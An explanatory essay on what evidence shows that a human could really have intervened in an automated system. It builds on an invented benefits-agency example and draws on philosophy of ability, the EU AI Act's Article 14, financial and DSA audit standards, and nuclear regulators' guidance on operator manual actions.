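# Evidence standards for showing that a human could have intervened in an automated system

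## What is claimed when someone says a human could have intervened

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by at least one person who can change what the system does or undo its results. Airlines, power stations, banks and welfare offices rely on it, and lawmakers often require it for automated decisions that seriously affect people's lives. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the system. An intervention is any human act that changes the system's behaviour or undoes its output. An override replaces, disregards or reverses a single output, and a stop halts the system and leaves it in a safe state.

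After an automated system causes harm, its operator often says that a person could have stopped it or reversed its decision. Auditors, regulators, courts and accident investigators ("assessors") then have to judge whether that is true. The operator may mean only that the software had a stop button, or that a trained person was at the button at the time and pressing it would have prevented at least some of the harm. These claims require different evidence, and an operator can prove the weaker one while the public thinks it is making the stronger one.

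### Five conditions, and how each can fail

An invented benefits agency pays claimants every Friday. At midnight before each payday, its system starts comparing claimants' records with employers' wage data and suspends payment to anyone who appears to earn too much. The run takes five hours. At six in the morning the agency sends its bank a payment file, and anyone suspended at that moment is not paid that day. Two people oversee the system. A reviewer, who works office hours, can reverse any single suspension. A duty manager, on call through the night, can stop the whole run, which should discard the night's suspensions so that everybody receives the previous week's amount.

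One night the wage file arrives with every entry duplicated. The system records 4,000 claimants as earning double their real wages and suspends their payments. They go unpaid on Friday morning, when some of them have rent due, and the agency's press office says that a human could have intervened.

The claim that a human could have intervened is true in the sense that matters to claimants only if five conditions held. The overseer must have had a sign they could notice, enough time to act on it, the authority to act, and a working control, and using that control must have been enough to prevent the harm. Any one condition can fail while the others hold.

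A claim that someone could have intervened requires a sign of the fault that this person could have noticed from where she sat. Suppose a fault creates duplicate entries six hours before the payment file is produced. The duty manager needs nobody's permission to stop the run, the stop control works, and a stop would prevent the payment errors. But her screen shows only how far the run has got, not its results, and the only trace of the duplicates is in a log that only the software supplier can open. She has no more reason to stop the run than on any other night. If investigators find the log entry a month later, it does not support the agency's claim that she could have intervened.

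If she has an alarm but it sounds at 5.56, she has four minutes before the file leaves and needs ten to rule out a false alarm. If the same alarm had sounded at two o'clock, she would have stopped the run with hours to spare. The time available starts at the first noticeable sign, so an operator who counts from midnight overstates it by nearly six hours. Whether it exceeded the time she needed has to be measured.

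Authority is harder to see from outside. On Friday morning the reviewer opens a case and notices the doubled wage. She has all day to act, and a button on her screen would pay the claimant by evening, before the rent is due. But her team leader has told the staff not to reverse any suspension until the supplier confirms the fault. Inspecting the software alone would not reveal that instruction.

A stop control can fail without anyone knowing. For example, a supplier might move a program to a new server while the stop button still sends its signal to the old one. When an alarm sounds, the manager presses the button and her screen changes to "stopped", but the program runs to the end.

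The button can also work without preventing all the harm. Suppose the manager presses it two hours into the run and the program halts within seconds, but 1,600 suspensions are already on record. The bank file is built from that record, which the stop was not designed to clear. Those 1,600 people go unpaid, as they would have without the intervention, while the other 2,400 get their money. An engineer who tested only whether the button halts the program would have passed it. The effect condition can therefore hold for some of the people at risk and fail for the rest.

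The agency's wording also hides the difference between reversing one suspension and reversing all of them. The reviewer can reverse any single suspension, but at six minutes a case, reversing all 4,000 would take her 400 hours, or fifty working days. Nor is it enough for the agency to show that different people each met some of its five conditions. If a claimant sees the suspension in the app and calls at four in the morning, the call-centre clerk has the sign that something is wrong, but the duty manager has the authority to act, so the agency must also show that the clerk could have reached her in time. A claim that an assessor can test names the overseer, the intervention, the occasion and the harm. An example is that the duty manager could have stopped the run that night, after an alarm at two and before the file left at six, and that 4,000 people would then have received their money.

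### Ability and opportunity

A swimmer tied to a chair can still swim in the sense that she has kept the skill, but she cannot use it until somebody unties her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, since every prerequisite is in place, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court and has no racquet.

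"Could have" is ambiguous in the same way as "can". *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) starts from three uses of these phrases that the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished. A speaker may mean only that someone has the ability to do something, only that they have the opportunity, or that they "really actually fully can here and now", which requires both. When the agency's press office says that a duty manager could have stopped the run, the sentence is true in the ability sense as long as duty managers know how to do it and the software lets them, even if her phone had no signal that night. In the opportunity sense, it is true even of a temporary clerk who sits in front of the live stop button and has no idea what it does. The claimants need the full sense, which requires both ability and opportunity, meaning the conditions that made intervention possible on that occasion.

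General abilities also differ in breadth. In an example from Kittle, Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while one particular song plays, whereas Margot can do it with any music. Both keep the ability when the room is silent and neither can use it, so they differ in the range of circumstances their abilities cover, not in opportunity. Speakers usually leave this range unstated. One duty manager may be able to stop a run on a Tuesday afternoon with the supplier's engineer on the telephone, while another can do it alone at three in the morning from a laptop at home. "Our managers can stop a run" is true of both, so an agency that makes this claim should also tell the assessor the circumstances in which its managers can do so.

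Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having a specific ability means having the general one and meeting a further condition, such as having an opportunity. An assessor who holds this view might establish the skill once and then ask only about the incident. On the rival view, a general ability is just the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. The second view is safer to work with because it gives the assessor reason to examine particular occasions, and enough different ones.

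An operator might say that the manager could have pressed the button even with no alarm, since nothing held her back. This is true only in the sense that someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes this simple ability from intentional ability, which requires some control over the outcome. How much control is disputed, and at least one recent critic doubts that "able" has this richer sense at all. But simple ability is useless for oversight. A manager who happened to halt the run at one o'clock for unrelated maintenance would save 4,000 people by luck, which no agency would offer as a safeguard.

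Whether the overseer did intervene is a separate question from whether she could have. A manager who missed an alarm because she had switched off her phone had an opportunity to intervene, while one whose alarm was never sent did not. The record of stop commands is blank in both cases, so the lack of a command doesn't show whether intervention was possible. An actual intervention is better evidence, since the overseer evidently had time to reach a control and the control had some effect, though the intervention may not have helped.

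That last point depends partly on the effect condition and partly on the rest of the world. If the bank's own computers had broken down that Friday, the duty manager could have intervened, in every sense Austin lists, but all 4,000 claimants would still have gone unpaid that day.

### Effective oversight, according to Sterz and colleagues

The five conditions describe a single occasion. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) addresses the related question of when oversight is effective in general. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things.

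Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. A "pseudo-option", such as a dead stop button or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default, does not qualify. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would do. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived overseer lacks it, and so does one watching a fleet of self-driving cars if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A racist overseer who overrides admissions software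 to push down applicants of colour fully meets the other three conditions but lacks fitting intentions.

Causal power covers both the control and the effect from the agency's case. It also covers much of authority, since a reviewer whose reversals the agency routinely undoes has only a pseudo-option. But an unattractive option still counts as real. Sterz and colleagues give the example of pressing a stop button for fun and halting a whole production line. So a reviewer who fears an awkward conversation has authority, but one whose team leader has forbidden reversals does not. An assessor has to judge the cases in between individually.

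Epistemic access requires a noticeable sign, meaning one that the person could recognise as a reason to act. If the two o'clock alarm reads "variance code 17" and nobody has told the manager what that means, she can see it but learns nothing from it. Self-control also affects epistemic access. Someone who has watched an uneventful screen for six hours may be unable to catch an alarm that a fresh and attentive person would, so the test should use the person the agency actually had on duty.

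Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as an inhibitor that can weaken the four conditions, not as a condition of its own. A few seconds' warning may leave the overseer without sufficient knowledge, and an override available for only a split second may leave her without causal power. This treatment is reasonable in a theory of what makes oversight good, but an assessor judging a single event does better to treat time as a separate condition, because it can be the only one that was not met.

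The largest difference is over intentions, and it narrows when the claim is about a past event. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer was morally responsible for reducing the risk in a past event if and only if she had sufficient causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They do not require fitting intentions. This is right for "could have", because a reviewer who saw the error, had the day free and did not care could have reversed the suspension. Her indifference explains why she did not, and it remains highly relevant to a regulator who wants to know whether the next reviewer will act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, although designers cannot rule out people with conflicting interests.

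If the three conditions amount to moral responsibility, an agency that says its duty manager could have intervened, in the full sense, comes close to saying that she was responsible for what happened, so operators should be careful about making this claim. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying their definition directly in law, where notions of responsibility vary. Overseers also seem to connect choice with responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to a drone crash, than participants who had one. These feelings don't prove what was possible, so an assessor who interviews the duty manager afterwards should distinguish what she felt from what she could have done.

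### Mistaken assumptions about authority and override

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper examines overly optimistic assumptions that organisations make about oversight and counters each with a real case. It does not offer legal interpretation.

One claim is that overseers have the authority to decide. In practice, the EDPS argues, they may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Overseers may also lack the authority altogether, as with the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory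 group whose members could see the problem but had no power to change how it applied the algorithm, so the group's existence would not have been proof of human oversight.

Another assumption is that overseers have a proper means of override. Interfaces may be slow or unclear, and some organisations configure their systems to favour the automation over manual input. The EDPS gives the example of Poland, where public job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change a category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use it. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS classes this as a missing mechanism, but the override existed, and most of what the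 EDPS describes is a shortage of time and authority, which an assessor who checked only the software would have missed.

The paper also warns against assuming that a system will hand over to a human when it meets a case it cannot handle. The system may have no mechanism for doing so, or it may register high uncertainty without treating that as a reason to hand over. In the benefits agency, unless somebody builds an alarm, staff get no sign that a night's run is going wrong.

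Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, comes closest to the invented agency. It compared tax data with the income that welfare claimants had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS treats this as a failure of fitting intentions, because staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system. That reading is generous to management and relies mostly on the word "theoretical". If a directive puts throughput ahead of accuracy, a clerk who stops to check is short of time and perhaps of authority. The difference matters to the staff, because the EDPS's reading implies that they could have intervened and did not care to, when they may have been unable to intervene except in the general sense.

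The EDPS adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This change usefully makes the need for permission explicit, but the conditions no longer cover an overseer who is tired or bored. The EDPS addresses that problem elsewhere, as a mistaken assumption that the overseer is up to the task.

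### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers have written part of this into the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The relevant duties concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category made up of certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must supply it in such a way that overseers are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

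- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A companion provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary authority, competence, training and support.

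Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers sign, authority and control in some form, and its provision for a halt in a safe state partly covers effect. It doesn't specify how quickly an intervention must work, so an assessor who objects to a stop that takes hold after the payment file has gone must rely on the word "effectively" or on the general aim of reducing risk. Sterz and colleagues, who studied a near-final version with the same five points, expected that the courts would have to work out what effectiveness means. As they also noticed, the list covers understanding of the output but not the input, and the benefits agency's trouble began with a faulty input file.

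None of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Article 14, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to those that count as high-risk because they are, or form part of, certain regulated products (Annex I). For some of those products, the Commission may limit particular requirements, including Article 14, where sector rules already give equivalent protection. The regulation also removes machinery from the main scheme and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

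A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers of those systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the invented agency's system counts as high-risk under Annex III and was running before December 2027, Article 14 would therefore not apply to it until August 2030, provided the agency left it unaltered.

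## Capability designed in and capability shown in operation

Article 14 regulates design, so a provider can comply fully and still sell software that the overseers at a particular agency have never stopped. That agency has a designed capability, because the system and its procedures allow the intervention. It has a demonstrated capability only when its overseers have carried out the intervention, in a test or in live operation. Proof of design is easier to produce, since most of it is already in the supplier's files, so an operator under pressure has good reason to offer it when asked what its staff can do.

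### Four grades of evidence

A human's ability to intervene can be designed in at two grades, specified on paper or built into the running system. It can also be demonstrated at two grades, in a test or in live operation.

The lowest grade of evidence is a page in the benefits agency's manual explaining how the duty manager stops a run, including which screen to open and which button to press. The page shows that someone foresaw the need to stop a run and gave the duty manager the authority to do it, but the button may never have been built, and the instructions may not match this year's software.

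To show that the running system contains the stop button, an engineer logs in to the live software as the duty manager, finds the button and traces its signal to the server that runs the program. He logs in as the duty manager because she can't use a button that only administrators can see. Tracing the signal would reveal a button still connected to the supplier's old server. These checks show that the right person has a control connected to the right machine, but not what happens when she presses it or whether she would know when to press it.

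In a practice run, the duty manager presses the button, and the agency checks that the next payment file carries the previous week's amounts. This shows that a person can use the control and that it has the intended effect, but only under test conditions. If she knew the date in advance, had the supplier's engineer beside her and did not have to decide whether an alarm was false, the test does not show whether she could notice a problem and decide to press the button.

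Live use provides some of the evidence that staged tests lack. A manager who stops a real run because of a real fault has noticed a sign that nobody staged and made a decision with people's rent at stake. But a record of three such stops does not show how many faults she missed, so she may have caught three out of three or three out of sixty. It is also weak evidence about the colleague who covers the alternate weeks.

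The grades run roughly from weaker to stronger, but a safeguard need not pass through them in order. A technician can stop a runaway server by cutting its power, even if no manual specifies that intervention. A test on a copy of the system is evidence about the live system only once someone has shown that the two match. A hard test at three in the morning can be better evidence than a live stop on a quiet afternoon with the supplier on the telephone. Even the highest grade is evidence only of the overseer's ability to intervene, and doesn't establish whether they had the opportunity on a particular night.

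### How financial auditors draw the line

Financial auditors make the same distinction when they test controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. US auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2201* (2007), a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). To test design effectiveness, they ask whether a control would prevent or catch serious errors if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, they ask whether the control does operate as designed and whether the people performing it have that authority and competence.

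An auditor who tests only the design of the agency's stop control may assume that the duty manager is competent and that nobody has forbidden them to act. The test of operation examines whether the agency had such a manager, which is most of what the unpaid claimants want to know.

The same division appears in the reports that suppliers commission on their own controls. A company that hands its payroll to a supplier cannot easily audit the supplier, so the supplier pays one auditor to write a report for all its customers. The international standard for these reports is ISAE 3402, and AUASB's *ASAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation* (2022) is the conforming Australian standard. A Type 1 report covers the description and design of the supplier's controls on one specified date. A Type 2 report covers a period, ordinarily at least six months, and adds a conclusion on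 whether the controls operated effectively throughout. It must also describe the auditor's tests and their results.

For a Type 1 report, the auditor has to establish, by observing and inspecting as well as asking, that the supplier has put the controls in place. The report therefore reaches the grade of a control built into the running system, but no higher. The AUASB states that good design alone gives no assurance that the supplier achieved its objectives, because the auditor has obtained no assurance about how the controls operated. The PCAOB likewise does not accept a supplier's report without tests of controls as evidence that the controls operated effectively.

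Auditors in the United States and elsewhere use the same two types for SOC 2 reports, which deal with security and related matters. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the computing platform on which METR, a nonprofit, evaluates AI models. Its auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet the organisation's security commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". Insight Assurance also assumed that Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform, was carrying out its share of the controls. Both conditions are standard, and they mean the report does not prove that the controls worked.

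Schellman's *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026), a Type 2 report on a company that hosts online discussion forums, shows how testing over a period can find failures that an auditor examining only design would have no reason to look for. The company's policy called for periodic reviews of who had access to its systems, and the auditors inspected the policy and found nothing wrong. When they asked for the completed quarterly reviews from June 2025 to May 2026, they found that staff had missed two of the four. Staff had also missed two of the four reviews of access to the data centres.

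Schellman still concluded that the controls as a whole had operated effectively. That is defensible because the opinion concerns the company's overall security commitments, and the auditors found that none of the departed employees they sampled had kept an active account, one of the problems an access review should catch. But an assessor who cares about one safeguard has to read the results for that safeguard. Even if the benefits agency produced a clean general opinion on its computer systems, the stop control could be among the exceptions or outside the scope.

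### Kinds of evidence and their weight

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. At the agency, inquiry means asking the duty manager whether she can stop a run, and observation means watching her do it. Inspection means reading the records of past stops, and re-performance means carrying out the procedure independently to see whether it gives the right result. Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective.

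International standards also include confirmation, evidence that comes directly from a third party. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the techniques that auditors of online platforms have taken from financial audit. For instance, the agency's bank could confirm which payment file it received on the morning after a stop, and the agency could not easily alter the bank's records.

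The ranking needs some adjustment when the control is a person. Re-performance suits the reviewer's work well: an assessor can take fifty suspensions that she upheld, re-examine the evidence and count how often he reaches a different answer. It suits the stop control poorly, because an assessor who presses the button himself tests only the button, not the duty manager. Watching her respond to a fault she did not expect is better evidence, even though observation ranks second from the bottom. The PCAOB allows for such exceptions by saying that the ranking "ordinarily" applies.

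Inspection varies most in value because it depends on what the document records. A log showing that a system was stopped is stronger evidence than a manual describing how to stop it, and a reviewer's signature falls between the two. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US auditors, advises that checking whether a reviewer signed off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review worked. Auditors have to look at how the reviewer found and investigated differences and what she concluded. The accounting firm KPMG warns that software that gathers evidence automatically may likewise confirm that a control exists without showing whether it is effective.

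How much one good result shows about other occasions also depends on whether a machine or a person produced it. The AUASB notes that seeing a manual control in place at one moment is no evidence about other moments. An automated control works the same way each time, so one careful check may be enough if the supplier also tightly controls changes to the program. An intervention usually combines both kinds of control. Halting the program after the button is pressed is automated, and a single test is strong evidence that it works. Noticing the alarm and deciding to press the button depend on the manager, who may do so on one day and not on another.

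The PCAOB requires less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. A single failed press of a stop button disproves the agency's claim that a human could have intervened while the fault was present, whereas a single successful press gives the claim only initial support.

### A crisis procedure and no crisis

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to commission an independent audit every year. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, by the accounting firm BDO, covers the social network X from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The duties BDO had to assess included Article 36, under which the European Commission can, in a crisis, order a platform to assess whether its service contributes significantly to a serious threat, take measures to limit that contribution, and report back. For X, that could mean people changing at short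 notice how a largely automated service behaves, which resembles a very large-scale override.

The auditors learned from staff that X had a process for such an order, and they read the documented procedure. They then tried to inspect a sample of past crises but found that the Commission had not ordered X to act under Article 36, so there was "no population to test". They concluded "positive with comments" because X had defined processes to meet the obligation if the need arose, and they recommended no changes.

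Near the front of its report, BDO lists fourteen obligations, including Article 36, for which nothing relevant occurred during the year. For these it assessed only the design, not implementation or operating effectiveness. The law gives auditors three possible verdicts, "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". A reader who sees only "positive with comments" cannot tell whether the auditors tested a safeguard and had reservations or assessed only its design.

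The verdict is almost trivially right as a finding on X's past compliance, because nobody can breach a duty to obey an order that was never given. But the auditors based it on X's readiness, for which they had only the lowest grade of evidence, an account from staff and a written procedure. BDO was stricter about ten provisions under Commission investigation. It declined to reach a conclusion on them because it could not obtain sufficient evidence, and that gap turned the overall opinion negative. Some difference in treatment is justified because an investigation, unlike a year without orders, is a warning sign, but X's procedure was still untested.

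Auditors had taken a similar approach in the first round of these audits, published in late 2024. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel found that most auditors tested cautiously and, on systemic risk, focused more on whether a platform had followed the steps than on whether its conclusions were right. Several stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. FTI Consulting, which audited X that year, was more demanding and recorded that it had not seen evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. So the rules allow an auditor to withhold a favourable finding when the evidence is missing.

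### From "a procedure existed" to "a human could have intervened"

The agency's press statement rests on a short argument:

1. A stop procedure existed.
2. Nothing prevented anyone from using it.
3. Therefore a human could have intervened.

Because the first premise uses the word "existed," it is true at any of the four grades. The agency can prove it by producing the manual, but the conclusion holds only if the button worked in the software version running that night. That requires a further premise, that the supplier built what the manual describes and that nobody had since broken it.

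The second premise is hard to establish from the agency's records. They contain no failed stop, error message or refused login, but nobody tried to stop the run, and most obstacles leave a trace only when somebody runs into them. The records would look the same if the stop button had been wired to an abandoned server. Similarly, the PCAOB does not let auditors infer that a control is effective because they found no errors in the accounts. They must test the control directly, although finding no errors may influence how much testing they do.

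Even if the second premise is true, it is not enough to show that a manager could have intervened. A manager who faces no obstacles may still have no alarm or may never have seen the stop screen, and a search for obstacles will not reveal either problem.

The conclusion also doesn't specify who "a human" is. At best, the two premises show that somebody with the right knowledge, looking at the right moment, would have been free to press a working button. The full claim is that the duty manager could have stopped the run after an alarm at two and before the file left at six. To support it, the agency would have to show that the alarm reached her telephone, that she had stopped a practice run of the same software version that spring, that her slowest rehearsal took, say, forty minutes from alarm to confirmed halt, and that a stop would have restored the previous week's payments. Each of these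 points needs its own evidence, and the manual provides none of it.

### Safeguards that nobody has had to use

An operator can object that requiring evidence of past use puts reliable systems at a disadvantage. An agency whose system failed every month could prove that its safeguard worked, while one whose system had run cleanly for ten years could not. Operators hope never to need some safeguards, such as an emergency stop or a response to a declared crisis, and those never used could never be proven. The usual audit methods do not help. The AUASB suggests that auditors may examine every instance of a control that operates only a few times a year, but a control that has never operated has no instances to examine.

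The objection defeats a demand for live use, but an assessor can still demand a demonstration, because one who finds no past cases to test can create some. BDO's list of procedures includes no such exercise, but an auditor in its position could have asked X to respond to a mock Commission order, delivered on a Friday evening, and recorded who picked it up, what they changed and how long it took. At the benefits agency, an assessor could feed a duplicated wage file into a practice run without warning the duty manager. Even one exercise would provide evidence beyond the safeguard's design, though how many are enough is a further question.

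Tests are an imperfect substitute for live use. Stopping a live system may do harm, so operators often have to rehearse on a copy and then show that the copy behaves like the original. Staff who suspect an exercise may also act faster, or more calmly, than they would in a real incident. A safeguard that has been tested but never used live therefore supports a narrower but still informative claim that an assessor can check. For example, an operator might report that managers stopped four unannounced practice runs this year, each within forty minutes, and have never had to stop a real one.

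If a control has been neither tested nor used, the accurate finding is that its design looks adequate and that nobody knows how it operates. Compliance practice makes it easy to blur this distinction. *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a help page by Spieler from a compliance software vendor, advises companies seeking a Type 1 report that if a control has had no occasion to operate, they may upload a text file to that effect alongside the policy. This is reasonable for a Type 1 report, which concerns design. The file becomes misleading only when someone later cites the report as proof that staff can respond.

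Missing evidence should be treated more harshly when there were interventions to test. Suppose the reviewer reversed 300 suspensions last year, and an auditor samples thirty of them but finds that two case files are missing. Under the AUASB standard, an auditor who cannot test a selected item by the planned method or a suitable alternative must count it as a deviation, so both missing files count against the control. If there were no reversals, there are no items to count as deviations. This gives an operator with poor records some incentive to claim that nothing happened, so an assessor should check that claim independently.

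### When evidence lapses

If the duty manager passes a realistic test in March, the result describes one version of the software, one manager and one level of workload, and it becomes weaker evidence as any of them changes. The PCAOB's factors that raise the risk attached to a control include similar changes in the volume or nature of transactions, in the key people who perform or monitor the control, and in the control itself or the process around it.

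A change to the system is the most obvious reason to repeat a test. If the supplier moves the program to a new server after the March test, that test shows only that the button worked before the move. A change of staff also matters, because the test showed what one person could do. If the manager who passed in March leaves in June, the agency still has the manual and the button, but it has no demonstrated capability until her successor passes the same test.

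A change in workload is easier to miss, because it can happen without any change to the software or the staff list. Suppose that in March the system suspended 20 claimants a day and the reviewer checked every case on the day it arose. At six minutes a case, that took her two hours. By October the system suspends 200 a day, which would take her twenty hours. She can check only 80 in an eight-hour day, so the March evidence stopped supporting the agency's claim once suspensions passed that number. The PCAOB gives a similar example from accounting software. A company designs an automated check on the assumption that a file will contain only positive amounts, and the check stops being effective when negative amounts begin to appear, although nobody has changed it.

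Standard-setters differ on how far auditors can rely on earlier tests. For a Type 2 report, the AUASB does not allow auditors to test less this year because a control worked last year, though problems found earlier may lead them to test more. The PCAOB lets auditors reduce testing in later years if they judge the risk to be lower. It also lets them carry forward an earlier test of an entirely automated control if they verify that the control has not changed and that the company's safeguards over program changes, access and computer operations still work. Even then, they must establish a new baseline after a time. The machine's part in a stop might qualify for this treatment, but the manager's part cannot because it is not automated, so annual retesting matters more for the manager than for the button.

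Test results go out of date even sooner for AI systems. Solarova and colleagues, who examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, argue that the inherited techniques check a control at one moment. These techniques suit fairly static systems such as ledgers, where a control that works today will work tomorrow unless somebody deliberately changes it. A recommender system's behaviour can change as it interacts with users. Spreading tests across a period, as Type 2 auditors do, answers part of this criticism, but it does not help if the operator replaces the model the week after the last test.

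Time alone also weakens evidence, because unreported changes accumulate. Insight Assurance signed its report on METR on 16 December 2025, but its opinion describes the controls as of 1 August, so the evidence was already four and a half months old by then. The report includes a warning, as BDO's does, that changed conditions may make controls inadequate and that compliance with procedures may deteriorate.

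Once a test has lapsed, the agency can claim only that its design allows the new duty manager to stop a run, until she has actually stopped one. The lapse is not evidence of failure, since she may be quicker than the old manager. The agency can limit the loss of evidence by deciding in advance which changes cancel a test result, such as a new software version, a new manager, a different alarm threshold or a daily caseload above the highest one tested. Where little has changed, a light check may be enough. The PCAOB accepts that when the risk is low, inquiry alone can be enough to carry a test result forward to the end of the year. In April, then, the agency may need only to call the supplier and look at the staff rota to keep relying on the March test.

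## Time available and time required

An assessor has to compare the time available with the time required. The time available is counted from the first noticeable sign of a fault. The time required is how long the person intervening needs to notice that sign, diagnose the fault, get authority, act and see the action take effect. A duty manager who stops a practice run in forty minutes has shown that she can stop one, but in a real incident this would not help the claimants if the payment file left after thirty minutes. The most developed method of comparing the two times comes from fire safety at nuclear power stations.

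### Operators in place of fire barriers

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged cables serving both a set of shutdown equipment and its backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to keep at least one set free of fire damage. Where both sets shared an area, a plant could separate them with a three-hour fire barrier, or with a one-hour barrier or twenty feet of clear space if it also installed fire detectors and automatic suppression. In the early 1990s a widely used barrier material turned out not to last as long as its rating. Instead of replacing it, some plants planned to send operators to close valves and pull fuses by hand during a fire.

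The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), usually cited as NUREG-1852, sets out how NRC staff should judge plans that rely on these actions. It is strict because the plant is relying on a person where the rules call for a barrier. Operators shut down the Browns Ferry plant by hand during the fire there, as the NRC acknowledged when it answered comments on a draft, but the NRC still went on to require barriers.

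NUREG-1852 is guidance and has no legal force. The NRC began writing its criteria into a binding rule but dropped the rule because it would have done little to reduce the number of plants asking for exemptions. The NRC published a draft of the guide in September 2006 and the final version in October 2007, for staff who review those requests. A plant that meets the criteria may still need detectors and automatic suppression to comply with the fire rules.

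### Feasible actions and reliable actions

The NRC defines an action as feasible if analysis and a demonstration show that operators can complete it within the time available. The action is reliable if different crews can also repeat it with a high success rate under realistically varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. The NRC deliberately did not quantify "high" and advised plants that needed an exact failure probability to use a full risk analysis instead.

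"Action" covers more than the moment when someone turns a valve. It includes recognising the need, deciding, fetching the procedure and any keys or tools, walking to the place, doing the work and checking that it had the desired effect. The NRC lays these steps on a timeline that starts at T0, the first indication of a fire. Diagnosis ends at T1 and the completed action at T2. T3 is the latest time at which the action still prevents the harm. The test for a reliable action is then:

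T2 + margin ≤ T3

During a nuclear plant fire, operators take preventive actions as soon as they know where the fire is, without waiting for equipment to malfunction. They take reactive actions only after an instrument shows trouble, such as a valve that has closed by itself, and they have worked out what to do. For reactive actions, the NRC wants the analyst to assume that the trouble starts at the worst possible moment. For example, if an emergency diesel generator loses its cooling water before it starts running, operators can keep it off and save it for later, but if it is already running under load, it could fail in three minutes. Because the time available depends so much on when the fault occurs, an average is the wrong figure to give an assessor.

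### What must be in place besides time

The remaining criteria concern whether the operator could carry out the timed steps during a fire. The analysis must consider heat, humidity, radiation, noise, poor lighting, smoke and toxic gas, where the operator works and along the route there and back. The equipment must be within reach and undamaged. For example, a fire that burns through a valve's control cable can make the motor overtighten the valve until nobody can turn it by hand.

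Operators need instruments that show them which action to take and whether it worked. The NRC is especially wary of faults that produce no alarm. If the only sign that a valve has closed is one indicator light going out and another coming on, an operator is likely to miss it, so the plant should post someone to watch the valve or have its procedure tell staff to check it often. Instruments that share a power supply can also fail together, and their false readings may look normal because they agree.

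The plant must also have written procedures, and everyone who might have to carry them out must have trained on them. It needs enough staff on every shift, and none of them may have other duties that interfere. Someone the plant is counting on to close a valve cannot also be fighting a fire. A duty manager who must also answer the agency's emergency telephone line would fail this criterion on a busy night, even if the rota lists her as on duty.

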